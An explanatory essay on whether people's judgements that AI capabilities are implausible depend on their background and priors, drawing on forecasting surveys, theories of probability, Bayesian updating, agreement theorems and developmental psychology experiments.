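# Whether judgements of implausible AI capabilities depend on the observer's background and priors

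## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Professionals who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what AI systems will be able to do in the next few years, and some dismiss as fanciful capabilities that others are already planning for. They may disagree partly because the technology is hard to predict. Their judgements may also depend on what they know about current systems, what they believed beforehand, and which profession or country they come from.

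In July 2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. None had done so before, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which came out shortly before the contest. Earlier forecasts of this result had differed. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who write about AI risk, compared their estimates. As Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance of a gold by 2025 at about 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. One reader put it at 30 per cent and, when asked why, could offer only an intuition. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, generalists with strong forecasting records gave the result a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent,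 according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Whether an 8 per cent chance counts as "implausible" depends on how people use the word, so it is better to compare numbers than adjectives. A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they give it. A *capability* is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, however many or few people use it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI researchers, similarly defines a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The distinction between capability and use matters because people can agree about capabilities and still disagree about the future. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly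 because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast such AI would come.

### Three claims that sound alike

"It depends on who you ask" can mean at least three things:

1. Variation: people differ in what they call implausible.
2. Pattern: the differences follow people's backgrounds in a regular way.
3. No better answer: there is no fact that makes one person's judgement better than another's.

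The Olympiad numbers show only that answers vary. To establish a pattern, a researcher has to record people's backgrounds and show that those who share one tend to answer alike. A commenter under Christiano's post supposed that most people working in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would give a figure above 16 per cent, while Christiano supposed that most academics in AI would agree with him, but neither had counted. Answers can also vary widely with little pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly survey known as LEAP, reports wide disagreement among experts but only small differences between the typical answers of different professions.

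The claim that no answer is better than another is a separate one, and even a perfect link between background and judgement would not support it. Suppose every economist gave some capability a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and every engineer gave it 50 per cent. The capability would still either arrive by 2030 or not, and over many such questions one profession would turn out to have put more probability on what happened. *Resolution* is forecasters' term for settling a question by what happened, under rules the organisers fixed beforehand.

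Two weaker claims are true. The first is that a single outcome seldom shows who judged better, since events to which a careful person gives a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in forty-three times. The second is that the outcomes of most questions are not yet known. When the Forecasting Research Institute first went back to its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. So we often can't tell yet whose judgement is better, but that doesn't make the judgements equally good.

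### Four ways an observer can matter

An observer's background could affect these judgements through four main mechanisms, each of which needs to be checked against the evidence.

People's forecasts may differ because they have different information about present systems. Every forecast starts from an *assumed baseline*, which is what the respondent believes AI can do, or what value they believe a quantity has, at the time of the forecast. This baseline can be out of date. In a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. One question was about SWE-bench Verified, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) made up of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The organisers first gave the best score so far as 55 per cent, and some weeks later updated the reference figure to about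 71, the score of OpenAI's o3 model. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some respondents with slower forecasts seemed, from their explanations, to be reasoning from the 55 per cent figure. They may have agreed with everyone else about the pace of progress and differed only about its starting point. For a related reason, Christiano revised his number significantly after looking up old Olympiad problems and the medal thresholds. If people disagree because they have different information, showing them the same facts should bring their forecasts together.

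Observers may differ in what they believed beforehand. A *prior* is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a *reference class* is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the case at hand. Two people who differ in these can draw different conclusions from the same scores. Christiano admitted that he had never worked on automated theorem proving and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so his 8 per cent was largely a test of an intuition. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how predictable the future is in general, with Yudkowsky spreading his probability more widely. Someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put human-level AI decades away, because they think the scores are a poor proxy for it. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between the forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose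 expected dates for human-level AI lie far apart. Another benchmark result would do little to narrow that gap.

Forecasters may give different answers because they are answering different questions. The Olympiad challenge that Yudkowsky had in mind required developers to release the AI openly before the first day of the contest. He thought this a silly obstacle, so his 16 per cent covered only whether the technical capability would exist. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, included the condition, and at one point had a median date of June 2026 from 286 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was about a large language model that the public can use, and had a median of November 2025 from 15 forecasters. The two figures come from different crowds and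 possibly different times, so the seven months between them don't measure the effect of the wording. But anyone who expects companies to keep their best systems to themselves should give different answers to the two questions, and a reader who overlooked the difference in wording could mistake this for inconsistency.

The last candidate is a personal stake in the answer. The heads of leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the typical LEAP expert expects, and their companies sell AI. Forecasters have stakes too. The institute asked superforecasters, the generalists with strong records, when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, the organisation behind the superforecasters, responded to their answers in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), where it objected to the word "bullish" and argued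 that the best forecasts come from superforecasters and AI together.

People with a stake in AI often also have good information about it, so it would be hasty to discount what they say. The head of an AI company has a reason to exaggerate but has also seen systems that outsiders haven't. To separate the effects of the stake and the information, a researcher would need to compare people with equal access and different interests, who are hard to find. Without them, a researcher can still give people a reason to answer honestly, as LEAP does by awarding prizes for accuracy.

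These four candidates overlap. An economist and a machine-learning engineer probably differ in what they have read, which past cases they think of first, how they understand the word "automate" and what they stand to gain. A difference in judgement between professions therefore shows that something about the observer matters, but not which of the four is responsible.

### The people who answer

Most of the comparisons involve two sorts of respondent, one of which is the *superforecaster*, a generalist who made very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Murphy and colleagues count people as superforecasters if they ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or if they have a very strong record on the public site Good Judgment Open. LEAP has 60 superforecasters and about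 1,400 members of the public.

A *domain expert* is a respondent whom the organisers chose for professional knowledge of the subject of the question. LEAP's 339 experts comprise 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, and all of them answer questions about mathematics, medicine and electricity. An authority on wages can therefore be answering questions about theorem proving with little more knowledge than a well-read amateur. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that specialists offer the most valid estimates of AI risk, but that very few know both their own field and the state of AI development. They suggested that some generalists could partly stand in for these specialists if they are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20 per cent likely happen about one time in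 five. We can learn only from resolved questions whether skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to AI.

Who replies to a survey also matters. People at the top AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of those whom Murphy and colleagues invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered. The share with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, rose from 14 per cent of those invited to 28 per cent of those who answered. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, the overall results hardly changed.

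### How researchers ask for a forecast

The simplest forecast to ask for is the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date. LEAP asked for the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median expert gave 60 per cent.

Researchers can also fix the probability and ask for the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert saw an even chance that AI would reach this success rate by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

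When the unknown is a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI, researchers usually ask for quantiles. A person's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. They think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below their 50th percentile, and has a one-in-four chance of falling above their 75th.

Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent. Half named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The year they report for a 50 per cent chance is where the averaged curve crosses 50 per cent, which may differ from the median respondent's answer. The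 two formats should produce matching answers, since anyone who gives 50 per cent by 2040 ought to name 2040 when asked for the even-chance year, but people may not answer that consistently.

In studies that use the Delphi method, respondents answer anonymously, get feedback on the group's answers, and answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies on AI between 2014 and 2024. Close agreement after several rounds is partly a result of the procedure, so it isn't comparable to the spread of answers in an ordinary survey.

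### Reading a median and a spread

Half of a group answers below the *median* and half above. The *interquartile range* runs from the value that cuts off the lowest quarter of answers to the value that cuts off the highest, and so covers the middle half. Neither figure alone can tell us whether background matters, as an invented example makes plain. Five engineers and five economists each give the chance, in per cent, that a robot will be able to repair a dishwasher by 2030. Here are two ways the answers might fall:

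| | Engineers | Economists | Medians | Interquartile ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 10, 15, 30, 45, 50 | 5, 10, 25, 40, 45 | 30 and 25 | 15–45 and 10–40 |
| Clustered | 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 | 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 30 and 25 | 29–31 and 24–26 |

The medians are five points apart in both rows, and that gap is the *between-group* disagreement. *Within-group* disagreement is the spread among the engineers, or among the economists, and it is large in the scattered row and small in the clustered one. You could always guess a respondent's profession from their number in the clustered row, but you would do little better than chance in the scattered one.

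Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can measure this because total variance is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is 6.25 in both rows, while the within-group part is 250 in the scattered row and 2 in the clustered row. Profession therefore accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in the scattered row and 76 per cent in the clustered row, although economists are on average more sceptical than engineers in both.

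"Within" can also refer to uncertainty inside one person's forecast, which can cause confusion. LEAP uses the word this way when it splits the variation in experts' forecasts into uncertainty within each forecaster and disagreement between forecasters, which account for 49 and 51 per cent of the variation across its questions. For example, the median expert forecast that generative AI will assist 18 per cent of US working hours in 2030. The interquartile range of the experts' middle estimates, which measures disagreement, was 9 to 30 per cent. The typical expert's own range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which measures uncertainty, was 9 to 28 per cent. These ranges are similar but could easily have differed, because experts can disagree widely while each is confident, or agree while each is very uncertain.

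The confidence interval around a group's forecast also differs from disagreement among individuals. It shows how precisely the average view has been estimated, so a larger sample narrows it even if individuals remain just as far apart. Grace and colleagues had a narrower interval in 2023 than in 2022, but they warn that this came from having 2,778 respondents instead of 738.

Even a forecast given as a percentage may not be a probability. LEAP asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23 per cent chance of that scenario. A reader objected in a comment on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that the two are different, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote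 may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording.

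## What probability theory says about improbability and observers

Even when a forecaster does mean a percentage as a probability, philosophers disagree about what it measures. It might be how strongly some body of evidence supports a claim, how strongly a person believes it, or a feature of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The choice affects whether a capability can be implausible for one person and likely for another. Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, consider whether an AI system will be able, by 2030, to run a small company for a year without human help. Ruth gives this a probability of 1 per cent and calls it implausible, while Omar gives it 20 per cent and thinks it is worth planning for.

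### Probability as a relation to evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) compared probability to distance in *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*. No place is distant in itself, and when we say that a town is three miles away, we leave the starting point unstated. He thought that a claim is likewise probable only in relation to some body of knowledge, and that calling it probable without specifying which is meaningless. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, calls the *Treatise* the seminal text of the logical interpretation of probability. In this interpretation, evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree, much as premises entail a conclusion, and logic determines the degree of support.

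Ruth's "implausible" then means "implausible given what I know". If Omar has read test results that Ruth hasn't, they can disagree and both be right, as two people in different places can give different distances to the same town. Keynes granted that a person's premises depend on "subjective factors peculiar to ourselves", but held that logic then fixes what those premises make probable, whatever anyone thinks. So if Ruth and Omar had exactly the same evidence and still disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong.

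When a forecast fails because something unlikely happens, people tend to conclude that the event was never unlikely. Keynes thought this as absurd as reaching a town and denying that it was ever three miles away.

Keynes also warned that evidence can make a claim probable on its own but fail to do so when combined with other evidence. For example, a high score on a mathematics benchmark may make it probable that an AI system can prove new theorems, but may not once we learn that the system's training data contained the answers.

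The weak point is the logical relation itself. In a review of the *Treatise*, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1922) denied that such a relation holds between every pair of propositions. For example, "Napoleon was a great general" gives no probability to "my carpet is blue". School mathematics and running a company are more closely related, but someone could reasonably doubt that success at one gives a definite probability of success at the other. Ramsey added that some probabilities may have numerical values that we can't work out because our logical insight is imperfect. So Ruth and Omar could share all their evidence, know that one of them is wrong, and have no way to find out which.

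### Probability as personal credence

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey said that he could not perceive Keynes's logical relations at all. He proposed to measure belief by the bets a person would accept. If Omar's credence is 20 per cent, he regards £20 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the capability arrives. Ramsey mainly required a person's credences to be consistent, so that nobody could sell them a set of bets that was certain to lose money overall.

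The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti came to a similar view independently and put it more fiercely. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he declared in capital letters that probability does not exist, and he classed belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints part of the preface with comments. De Finetti thought that all that matters is how much the person knows, even if the facts are already settled or somebody else knows them. Someone who doesn't know the 2001st to 3000th digits of π can therefore treat them exactly like random ones, although arithmetic fixes every one.

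Whether an existing AI model could already solve some problem, given the right instructions, is largely a settled fact that nobody has discovered yet. A credence of 10 per cent makes sense there even if nothing about the matter is random. The statistician Harold Jeffreys took the opposite view of such cases, writing that, given the rules of mathematics, the 10,000th digit of *e* is either certainly a 5 or certainly not. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who wrote the comments for Bayesian Spectacles, sides with de Finetti and asks why we should take all of mathematics as given when we consider a digit, but not all of physics when we consider a coin toss.

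If de Finetti was right, "implausible" means "implausible to me", so Ruth's and Omar's judgements do not contradict each other. Different information can still explain much of why they differ. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace, who two centuries ago named differences in people's data as a principal cause of their differing opinions. Laplace imagined three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white, and asked for the probability that a ball from urn C is black. Someone who knows only this should answer one third. Someone who has also seen that urn A holds white balls should answer one half, and someone who has seen that A and B both do should be certain that the ball is black.

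Unlike Keynes, de Finetti allowed Ruth and Omar to assign different probabilities even when they have the same data, and he did not object to either prior on its own.

### Probability as chance

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, accepted personal credences but argued that we also need objective chance. He wrote that a tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, whatever anyone believes and whether or not similar atoms exist. Barry Loewer likewise holds that chances must be independent of our beliefs to play their part in laws, causes and explanations.

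Lewis connected chance to belief through his Principal Principle. If you are sure that the chance of an event is 50 per cent, your credence in it should be 50 per cent, unless you have more direct evidence of the outcome, such as a report from someone who saw it. If you aren't sure of the chance, your credence should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone has 27 per cent credence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 22 per cent that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent that it is 80 per cent. That person's credence in heads should be 62 per cent.

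Ruth and Omar could agree about every such chance and still have very different credences in the capability. Suppose both think it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if today's training methods are good enough, and practically none if they aren't. If Ruth thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the methods are good enough, her credence in the capability is 1 per cent. Omar would have to put that chance at 40 per cent to reach his credence of 20 per cent. Their disagreement is about training methods, so arguing about companies wouldn't address it.

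Chances also change with time. Lewis imagined a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42 per cent chance of reaching the centre by noon. Bad turnings lower the chance to 26 per cent by 11:30, and luck then raises it to 78 per cent by 11:45. The chance of an AI capability would also change as companies raised money and ideas failed or worked, so someone who called it unlikely in 2021 and someone who called it likely in 2025 could both have been right. But Ruth and Omar are speaking on the same day, so if they both mean the chance, at most one of them is right.

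It is unclear whether a capability that nobody has built has a chance of this kind. Lewis was thinking mainly of coins and atoms, and said that only caution stopped him from giving every proposition a chance. Whether an AI system can run a company by 2030 depends on investors, engineers, chip factories and the behaviour of the software. If truly random processes affect any of these enough, the outcome has a chance today that doesn't depend on any observer. Lewis later held that if the world is deterministic, there are no chances strictly between 0 and 1. Other philosophers define chances by the overall pattern of events, which allows such chances in a deterministic world too, but it's hard to say what pattern would fix the chance of something with so few precedents.

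There may well be a "real" chance that a particular AI milestone arrives by a given date, but nobody can measure it. Physicists can estimate the chance that a tritium atom decays by counting decays among many atoms, but the milestone gives them only one outcome to observe. Appealing to the "real" chance therefore gives Ruth no new argument against Omar.

The one clear exception is a capability that has been proved impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An AI system running on ordinary computers therefore has zero chance of doing so, whatever the observer's profession. Very few of the capabilities that people call implausible have been proved impossible in this way.

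### The same evidence and different priors

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change in response to evidence, and is simplest to state in odds. A credence of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99, and a credence of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. To update, you multiply your odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

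Suppose an AI system gets a high score on a test of business tasks. Ruth and Omar both think such a score 50 per cent likely if the capability is coming by 2030 and 10 per cent likely if it isn't, so the ratio is 5. Ruth's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, which is a credence of 5/104, or about 5 per cent. Omar's go from 1:4 to 5:4, which is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Here is what happens if more evidence of the same strength arrives:

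| Pieces of evidence | Ruth's odds | Ruth's credence | Omar's odds | Omar's credence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 | 1% | 1:4 | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 5:99 | 5% | 5:4 | 56% | 51 |
| 2 | 25:99 | 20% | 25:4 | 86% | 66 |
| 3 | 125:99 | 56% | 125:4 | 97% | 41 |
| 4 | 625:99 | 86% | 625:4 | 99% | 13 |
| 5 | 3125:99 | 97% | 3125:4 | 99.9% | 3 |

The gap between Ruth and Omar grows before it shrinks. After two pieces of evidence they are more than three times as far apart in percentage points as when they started, although they agree about how strong each piece is and neither has made a mistake. Ruth is about two test results behind Omar, and reaches the 56 per cent he held after one result when she has seen three. An onlooker who saw only their answers might mistakenly think that she was ignoring the evidence.

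The statistician I. J. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, used the word "plausibility" for the logarithm of the odds. On his scale, each test result adds the same amount to Ruth's plausibility as to Omar's, so the gap between them never changes. It stops mattering only once both are near certainty. If Ruth had ruled the capability out by giving it a credence of exactly zero, instead of thinking it very implausible, no test result could have changed her view, because zero multiplied by five is still zero. For this reason, Lewis considered it unreasonable to start with zero credence in anything that is possible.

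The table assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the capability was coming, one high score would not help us predict the next. Benchmark scores are often not independent in this way. If three tests measure almost the same skill, three high scores may provide little more evidence than one, and Omar would be rash to be 97 per cent confident.

It also assumes that Ruth trusts the tests. Suppose instead that she has 80 per cent credence that the developers trained the system on the test questions, which would make a high score 90 per cent likely whether or not the capability is coming. If they didn't, she uses Omar's figures of 50 and 10 per cent. Overall, she then thinks a high score is 82 per cent likely if the capability is coming (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 74 per cent likely if it isn't (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The ratio is only 1.1, so a high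 score raises her credence in the capability from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

More high scores of this kind don't persuade Ruth. If one leak would have affected all three tests, three high scores together have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 for her, which is less than a single score had. She stays at 1 per cent, while Omar, who never suspected a leak, goes to 97 per cent. Her credence in the leak rises from 80 per cent to 99.9 per cent, because a leak would produce a run of high scores. Ruth has followed Bayes' rule throughout. A different sort of evidence could change her mind, such as a test that outsiders wrote after the system's training had ended.

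### Which past cases to count

Ruth and Omar could have reached their estimates of 1 per cent and 20 per cent by counting how often similar things have happened. The result depends on the reference class, meaning which cases they count as similar. Suppose Ruth looks at 100 technologies whose makers promised them within five years, and finds that one arrived on time. Omar looks at 50 cases in which benchmark scores rose as fast as they are rising now, and finds that in ten of them AI could do the corresponding job within five years. Both have counted correctly, and the milestone belongs to both classes, since companies have promised it and the scores are rising.

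They could try a narrower class that has both features, but it might contain only four cases, too few to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 20 per cent. If they keep adding features, the class will eventually contain only the milestone itself, which has no track record. They could also average their figures and get 10.5 per cent, but their counts don't justify weighting the two classes equally.

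In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek (2023) uses his own lifespan to show why it is hard to choose a reference class. Intuitively, all the evidence relevant to how long he will live determines the right class, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless we already appeal to probabilities. Ruth and Omar likewise each had to take a view about AI before starting to count. Ruth counts promises because she thinks that a company's promise is a poor guide to when the product will work, and Omar counts benchmark trends because he thinks that scores carry over to jobs. Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define it by frequencies.

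Some reference classes are still worse than others. If Ruth had used "overpromised technologies", she would have selected cases that failed, which guarantees a success rate near zero. The class should contain everything that makers promised, including technologies that arrived on time and that people no longer think of as promises. Omar has to watch for the same fault, because people remember the benchmarks that AI systems mastered and forget the ones that researchers dropped. He should also ask whether the tests on his list were chosen because they were easy to score, since running a company is not easy to score.

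### When people ought to end up agreeing

The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior and update by Bayes' rule on different private information, their credences in a claim must be equal if those credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires each person to know the other's credence, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Only the credences must be common knowledge, so neither person needs to reveal their evidence.

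The proof relies on the idea that another person's credence is evidence. If Omar had the same prior as Ruth and his credence is now 20 per cent, he must have seen something that raised it, and Ruth should take this into account. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that, if there are finitely many possible pieces of information, two people with the same prior who keep telling each other their updated credences will agree after finitely many rounds.

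People can agree in this way without having used all the evidence they have between them. Suppose Ruth sees one fair coin land and Omar sees another, and the claim is that the coins match. Each gives it a probability of 50 per cent, and exchanging percentages would never change that. But if either of them said whether their coin had landed heads or tails, the other would know whether the claim was true. A panel of experts who compare only their probabilities could also agree while leaving evidence unused.

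The more important limit of Aumann's theorem is that it assumes a common prior. Ruth and Omar started from different priors, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will agree. It also doesn't apply if Ruth thinks Omar updates badly or is exaggerating to sell something. When two people know each other's forecasts and still differ, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, but neither person is necessarily at fault.

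In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped the assumption of a common prior and considered people who start with different credences, see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts of all future data will, with probability one, become arbitrarily close. The table shows this on a small scale, with Ruth and Omar three points apart after five results.

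This result is weaker than it sounds when applied to AI. Blackwell and Dubins did not show how fast opinions must merge, so people may still disagree about a forecast for 2030 when that year arrives. The result also requires people to see the same data, but an engineer at an AI company sees experiments that an economist never hears of. Their opinions merge only about future observations, which may not include what they care about. If every test leaked, Ruth and Omar could come to expect the same scores and still disagree about whether the system was any good at business. Finally, the "probability one" comes from the people's own credences. They should be certain that they will come to agree, but an onlooker who shares neither of their views has no such guarantee.

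### Whether the evidence allows more than one answer

None of this shows whether Ruth and Omar were both reasonable to begin with. According to the *uniqueness* thesis, a body of evidence makes only one credence in a claim rational. *Permissivists* think that it sometimes allows several. Keynes's view leads naturally to uniqueness, and de Finetti's is about as permissive as a view can be. If economists and engineers had the same evidence and still gave different answers, uniqueness would imply that at least one group was reasoning badly, while under permissivism both might be reasoning well.

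Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) contains the best-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, and the juror has a pill that will produce one of these beliefs at random. The evidence allows whichever belief results, so the juror seems to have no reason to weigh the evidence instead of swallowing the pill. Since that's absurd, White concludes, the evidence can't have allowed both. Similarly, if Ruth grants that 20 per cent would have been just as rational as her own 1 per cent, it is hard to see why she should rely on her figure when she decides what to prepare for.

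Miriam Schoenfield answers this in *Permission to Believe* (2014). People have *epistemic standards*, roughly their ways of getting from evidence to belief, and these can differ without anyone being irrational. Someone who holds a set of standards also thinks they tend to lead to the truth. Ruth does have a reason to prefer her reasoning to the pill, because she expects her own standards to do better than a random choice.

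Schoenfield applies this to the discovery that a belief depends on one's background. For example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth that people who studied at Harvard rejected, and realised that he would probably have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. On Schoenfield's account, such a discovery should worry you if it suggests that you misjudged the evidence by your own standards. If it shows only that another education would have given you different but also rational standards, you needn't change your mind. An economist who learns that engineers are more optimistic about AI should therefore ask what explains the difference before deciding whether to change their view.

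White can reply that this reassurance is too easy to get, because everyone thinks well of their own standards, including people whose standards are poor. Ruth can't show that hers are more reliable without using them.

Thomas Kelly gives a different defence of permissivism in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013). Following William James, he says that we have two aims in forming beliefs, to gain truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims conflict. A cautious person waits for more evidence than a bold one before believing something, and no rule of reason fixes how cautious to be. The argument works better for plain belief than for credences, since a person with a 20 per cent credence hasn't taken a yes-or-no position that could be an error. Kelly also argues, more simply, that if two careful people study the same evidence about an election and their credences in the result differ very slightly,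 it is hard to believe that at least one of them must be irrational.

Kelly's point about small differences seems right, and the range of permitted probabilities may be fairly wide for AI milestones with few precedents. But it doesn't follow that the range includes both 1 per cent and 20 per cent. Ruth's and Omar's odds differ by a factor of about 25, and a permissivist can consistently say that one of them has misjudged the evidence.

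### Relative but not arbitrary

Many scientists have distrusted personal credences because they seem to permit anything. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* reports the charge that de Finetti's theory licenses states of mind "that we would normally call crazy", and quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher's complaint that such probabilities measure "merely psychological tendencies". The charge is partly right, since a person can have strange priors without breaking any of de Finetti's rules, but those rules don't permit every set of credences.

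Credences can be incoherent. Suppose someone gives a capability a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and elsewhere gives it a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. Anything that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2035, so the later date can't be less likely. Given these credences, this person would consider £30 a fair price to pay for a ticket worth £100 if the capability arrives by 2030, and £20 a fair price at which to sell a ticket worth £100 if it arrives by 2035. Making both trades leaves them £10 down. They lose that £10 if the capability arrives by 2030, because the two payouts cancel out, and also if it hasn't arrived by 2035, because neither ticket pays. If it arrives in between, they lose another £100. A different background can't justify these credences. In Bayesian Spectacles, Wagenmakers remarks that real people's beliefs are never fully coherent, so almost everyone falls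 short of the standard in de Finetti's theory.

Ruth and Omar are both coherent, so this test can't separate them, but scoring their credences against outcomes can. De Finetti ran a contest that scored people's probabilities for football matches against the results. One common rule, under which lower scores are better, squares the difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ruth gives 1 per cent, and Omar 20 per cent, to each of a hundred different AI capabilities. If twenty of them arrive, Ruth's average score is 0.196 and Omar's is 0.160. If only one arrives, hers is 0.010 and his is 0.046.

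## Laboratory experiments on judging what is possible

Scores show whose credences were more accurate, but not how people formed them. Ruth and Omar formed theirs by counting past cases, which few people do when they hear about a surprising capability. Psychologists have studied what people do instead, mostly by asking about events unrelated to AI.

### Telling the improbable from the impossible

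In the first experiment of *Improbable or impossible?*, Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged 4 to 8, and 16 adults, whether various strange things could happen in real life. Some were impossible, such as walking through a wall or eating lightning for dinner. Others were only improbable, such as keeping a lion as a pet or making a building shaped like a coffee mug. The children agreed with the adults about the impossible events, but often said that the improbable ones couldn't happen either, contrary to the common assumption that young children think almost anything can happen.

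Children become more likely to judge improbable events possible as they get older. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, report that 4-year-olds rejected improbable events nearly as often as impossible ones. The 6-year-olds rejected improbable events about half the time, and even the 8-year-olds accepted fewer than adults did.

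Children who deny that improbable events could happen do not seem to be taking "could" to mean "is allowed to". Pabla and her colleagues asked 159 children aged 4 to 7 about twelve events. About half were asked whether someone could, for example, have a pet peacock, and the rest whether someone had ever had one. The second question has nothing to do with permission, so if children had misunderstood "could" in this way, those asked the second question should have accepted many more of the improbable events. Both groups mostly said no to them. Across all the events, the wording made no significant difference, though its effect varied with the kind of event. In a second experiment, children heard that somebody claimed, for example, to have a pet peacock, and they mostly denied that such claims could be true.

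So young children seem to go from "I have never come across this" to "this has never happened" and on to "this can't happen". In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts, then asked whether a related improbable event was possible. Their results fit this account, as children accepted the event more readily when it resembled something improbable that they already knew about. Children may instead try to imagine how an event could come about, and reject it if they fail. Some evidence supports this too, since hearing about a possible cause sometimes makes children more willing to accept an event. But Pabla and colleagues note that many children still say an event is impossible after hearing about a similar event or a possible cause.

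An adult who judges AI capabilities by trying to remember something similar has only one or two cases to compare. Suppose someone asks whether an AI system could run a chemistry laboratory overnight. An engineer who has watched a model repair software for hours knows of a similar case, and a lawyer who has only used a chatbot to shorten emails may not. The two could reason in the same way and still disagree about whether the idea is far-fetched. None of the experiments with children tested this, and adults know many more cases than children do and can ask themselves whether they have overlooked any.

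Where children grow up also affects what they say is possible, at least when the question is about breaking social rules. Pabla and colleagues describe a study by Chernyak and colleagues of children aged 4 to 11 in the United States and Nepal. The children judged whether someone who normally follows a social rule could choose to break it, for example by saying something mean to a friend. Younger American children often said no and older ones said yes, but Nepalese children often said no at every age. The study was only about social rules, so it gives no reason to expect Nepalese and American engineers to disagree about AI.

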